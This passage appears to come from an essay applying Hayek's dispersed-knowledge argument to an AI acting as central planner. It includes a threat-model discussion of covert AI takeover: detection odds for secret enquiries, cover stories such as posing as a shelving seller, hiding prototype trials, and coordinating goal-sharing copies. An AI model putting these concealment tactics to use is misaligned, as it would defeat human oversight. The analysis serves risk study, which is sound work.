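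Even a uniform factory needs somebody to discover better ways of working. Thinking Machines gives the example of Toyota, which in 2014 brought skilled craftsmen back to its automated production lines to develop the knowledge that the machines would use. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, said that people need knowledge and skill "to teach the machine". Robots that only repeat what people have taught them need this help, but a machine that could try a new grip or a different welding speed and measure the result might do some of the craftsmen's work itself.

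Some facts don't exist until somebody has tried something. Reed doubts that even a much better AI could design a superior military drone from start to finish without hearing from soldiers at the front or watching its first prototypes crash. This is plausible, but an AI with a workshop could build and test a hundred prototypes in a week. Trials hold a planner back more when they can't be sped up. A new road surface has to go through a winter to show how well it survives, although laboratory tests can give a good idea earlier. Other trials allow only one attempt. An AI can't rehearse seizing power in the real world, for example, because a failed rehearsal would warn everybody.

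People may also hide what they know. Soviet directors hid spare machines to protect their bonuses, and a planner could often have made honesty more profitable. But a bonus may not persuade someone who wants the whole project to fail, such as a haulier who hates the power station and says nothing about the April floods. The planner might still learn about the floods from a farmer or a postman, since everyone who uses the road knows about them. The planner is much more vulnerable when only one or two people know something, for example if only one engineer knows which valve in an old plant sticks. Open resistance also creates new facts. If protesters block a different road every day, the planner cannot use past traffic records to predict where they will be tomorrow.

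### The cost of secrecy

An AI that carries out a plan openly for its owner can advertise for local advice, hold a public meeting or pay a haulier for an afternoon's help. An AI has to be more careful if other people would stop its plan once they knew about it, because its questions may reveal the plan.

Suppose it needs one fact from each of 50 warehouses, and every enquiry has a 1 per cent chance of making somebody suspicious enough to investigate. The chance that at least one does is

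1 − 0.99^50,

or about 40 per cent. For 200 warehouses, it is about 87 per cent. Gosplan had many problems with its questionnaires, but it could at least send them out.

The AI could lower the risk by giving innocent reasons for its questions. For example, a company that actually sells shelving can ask warehouses about their stocks without surprising anyone. The AI could also buy existing data or use records it already has. But these methods all limit what it can ask and how well it can check the answers. Secrecy also makes it harder to run trials, since a test in which a hundred drones crash, for example, is hard to hide.

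Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how serious this would be. Hanson pointed out that if an AI took two years to become powerful enough to take over, and people noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". Governments have kept large weapons programmes secret for that long, but those programmes had thousands of people who were in on the secret and could ask one another questions and test things on guarded land. An AI that shared its secret only with its own copies would have to learn a great deal from people who did not know what they were helping with.

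The knowledge problem is likely to be worse for a hidden plan than for an open one of the same size. This is somewhat reassuring about takeover by stealth, as long as people who notice something strange report it and somebody acts on the report. It is much less reassuring if an AI can pursue a harmful goal openly because its owner supports it or because its project looks like an ordinary business.

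### Whether using local agents proves Hayek right

Acemoglu thinks Hayek's arguments are best understood as a call for decentralisation in general. He quotes Hayek's view that rapid adaptation to change requires leaving final decisions to people who know the circumstances. On this reading, an AI that sends thousands of copies to make decisions on the spot is following Hayek's advice, and may seem to have given up central planning.

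Hayek was right that knowledge is dispersed among many people, and a planner that ignores this will do badly. He also defended a system in which many people pursue their own plans with their own property. An AI can use dispersed knowledge without adopting that system by fixing the goal and letting its copies choose the means.

Human organisations already leave some of the decisions in a large plan to the people carrying it out. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports an example from the economist Glen Weyl. Under the Kaizen system, which Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War, managers gave workers selected information about the whole production process, and the workers became better at improving their own part of it. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so the managers had to guess what would be most useful. The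 workers made many of the decisions, but the company still decided that they would make cars.

An AI could coordinate its copies in a similar way. Suppose it has one spare transformer and 20 sites that could use it. The copy at each site works out how many days the transformer would save there and sends the centre only that number. The fourth site would save nine days and the eleventh would save four, so the centre sends the transformer to the fourth. It doesn't need to know that the fourth site's own transformer is stuck in a harbour, just as Hayek's tin users don't need to know about the mine. Some of 20 human managers would exaggerate the days saved, but copies that share the goal have no reason to.

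This also changes the problem that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig studied. In their model, café managers work harder if they own their cafés, so taking control away from them reduces their effort. A copy that shares the centre's goals will work equally hard whoever is in charge. The AI can therefore move each decision to wherever the best information is, and move it back the next day if that changes, without the resentment this would usually cause in a human organisation.

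This depends on the copies continuing to share the goal. If each one learns from a different site, their aims could diverge, and a copy that had spent two years on one power station might start to protect that station at the expense of the rest. The centre could check for this or replace the copies regularly, but replacing them would lose some of what they had learned.

Copies that do stay alike tend to make the same mistakes, like canneries that all rely on the same model. Drago and Laine argue that people with different aims follow different paths and so notice different things, and that a group of identical people has duller ideas. A market gets this variety without anyone arranging it, but an AI would have to create it on purpose, for example by giving some copies different assumptions or by paying outside engineers to look for faults.

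How much variety a planner needs among its copies depends on the task. Thousands of engineers have built power stations, and the records cover most of the ways a station can go wrong, so 20 similar copies might build 20 good ones. Inventing a new kind of power station would take far more variety, because no records yet show which designs fail.
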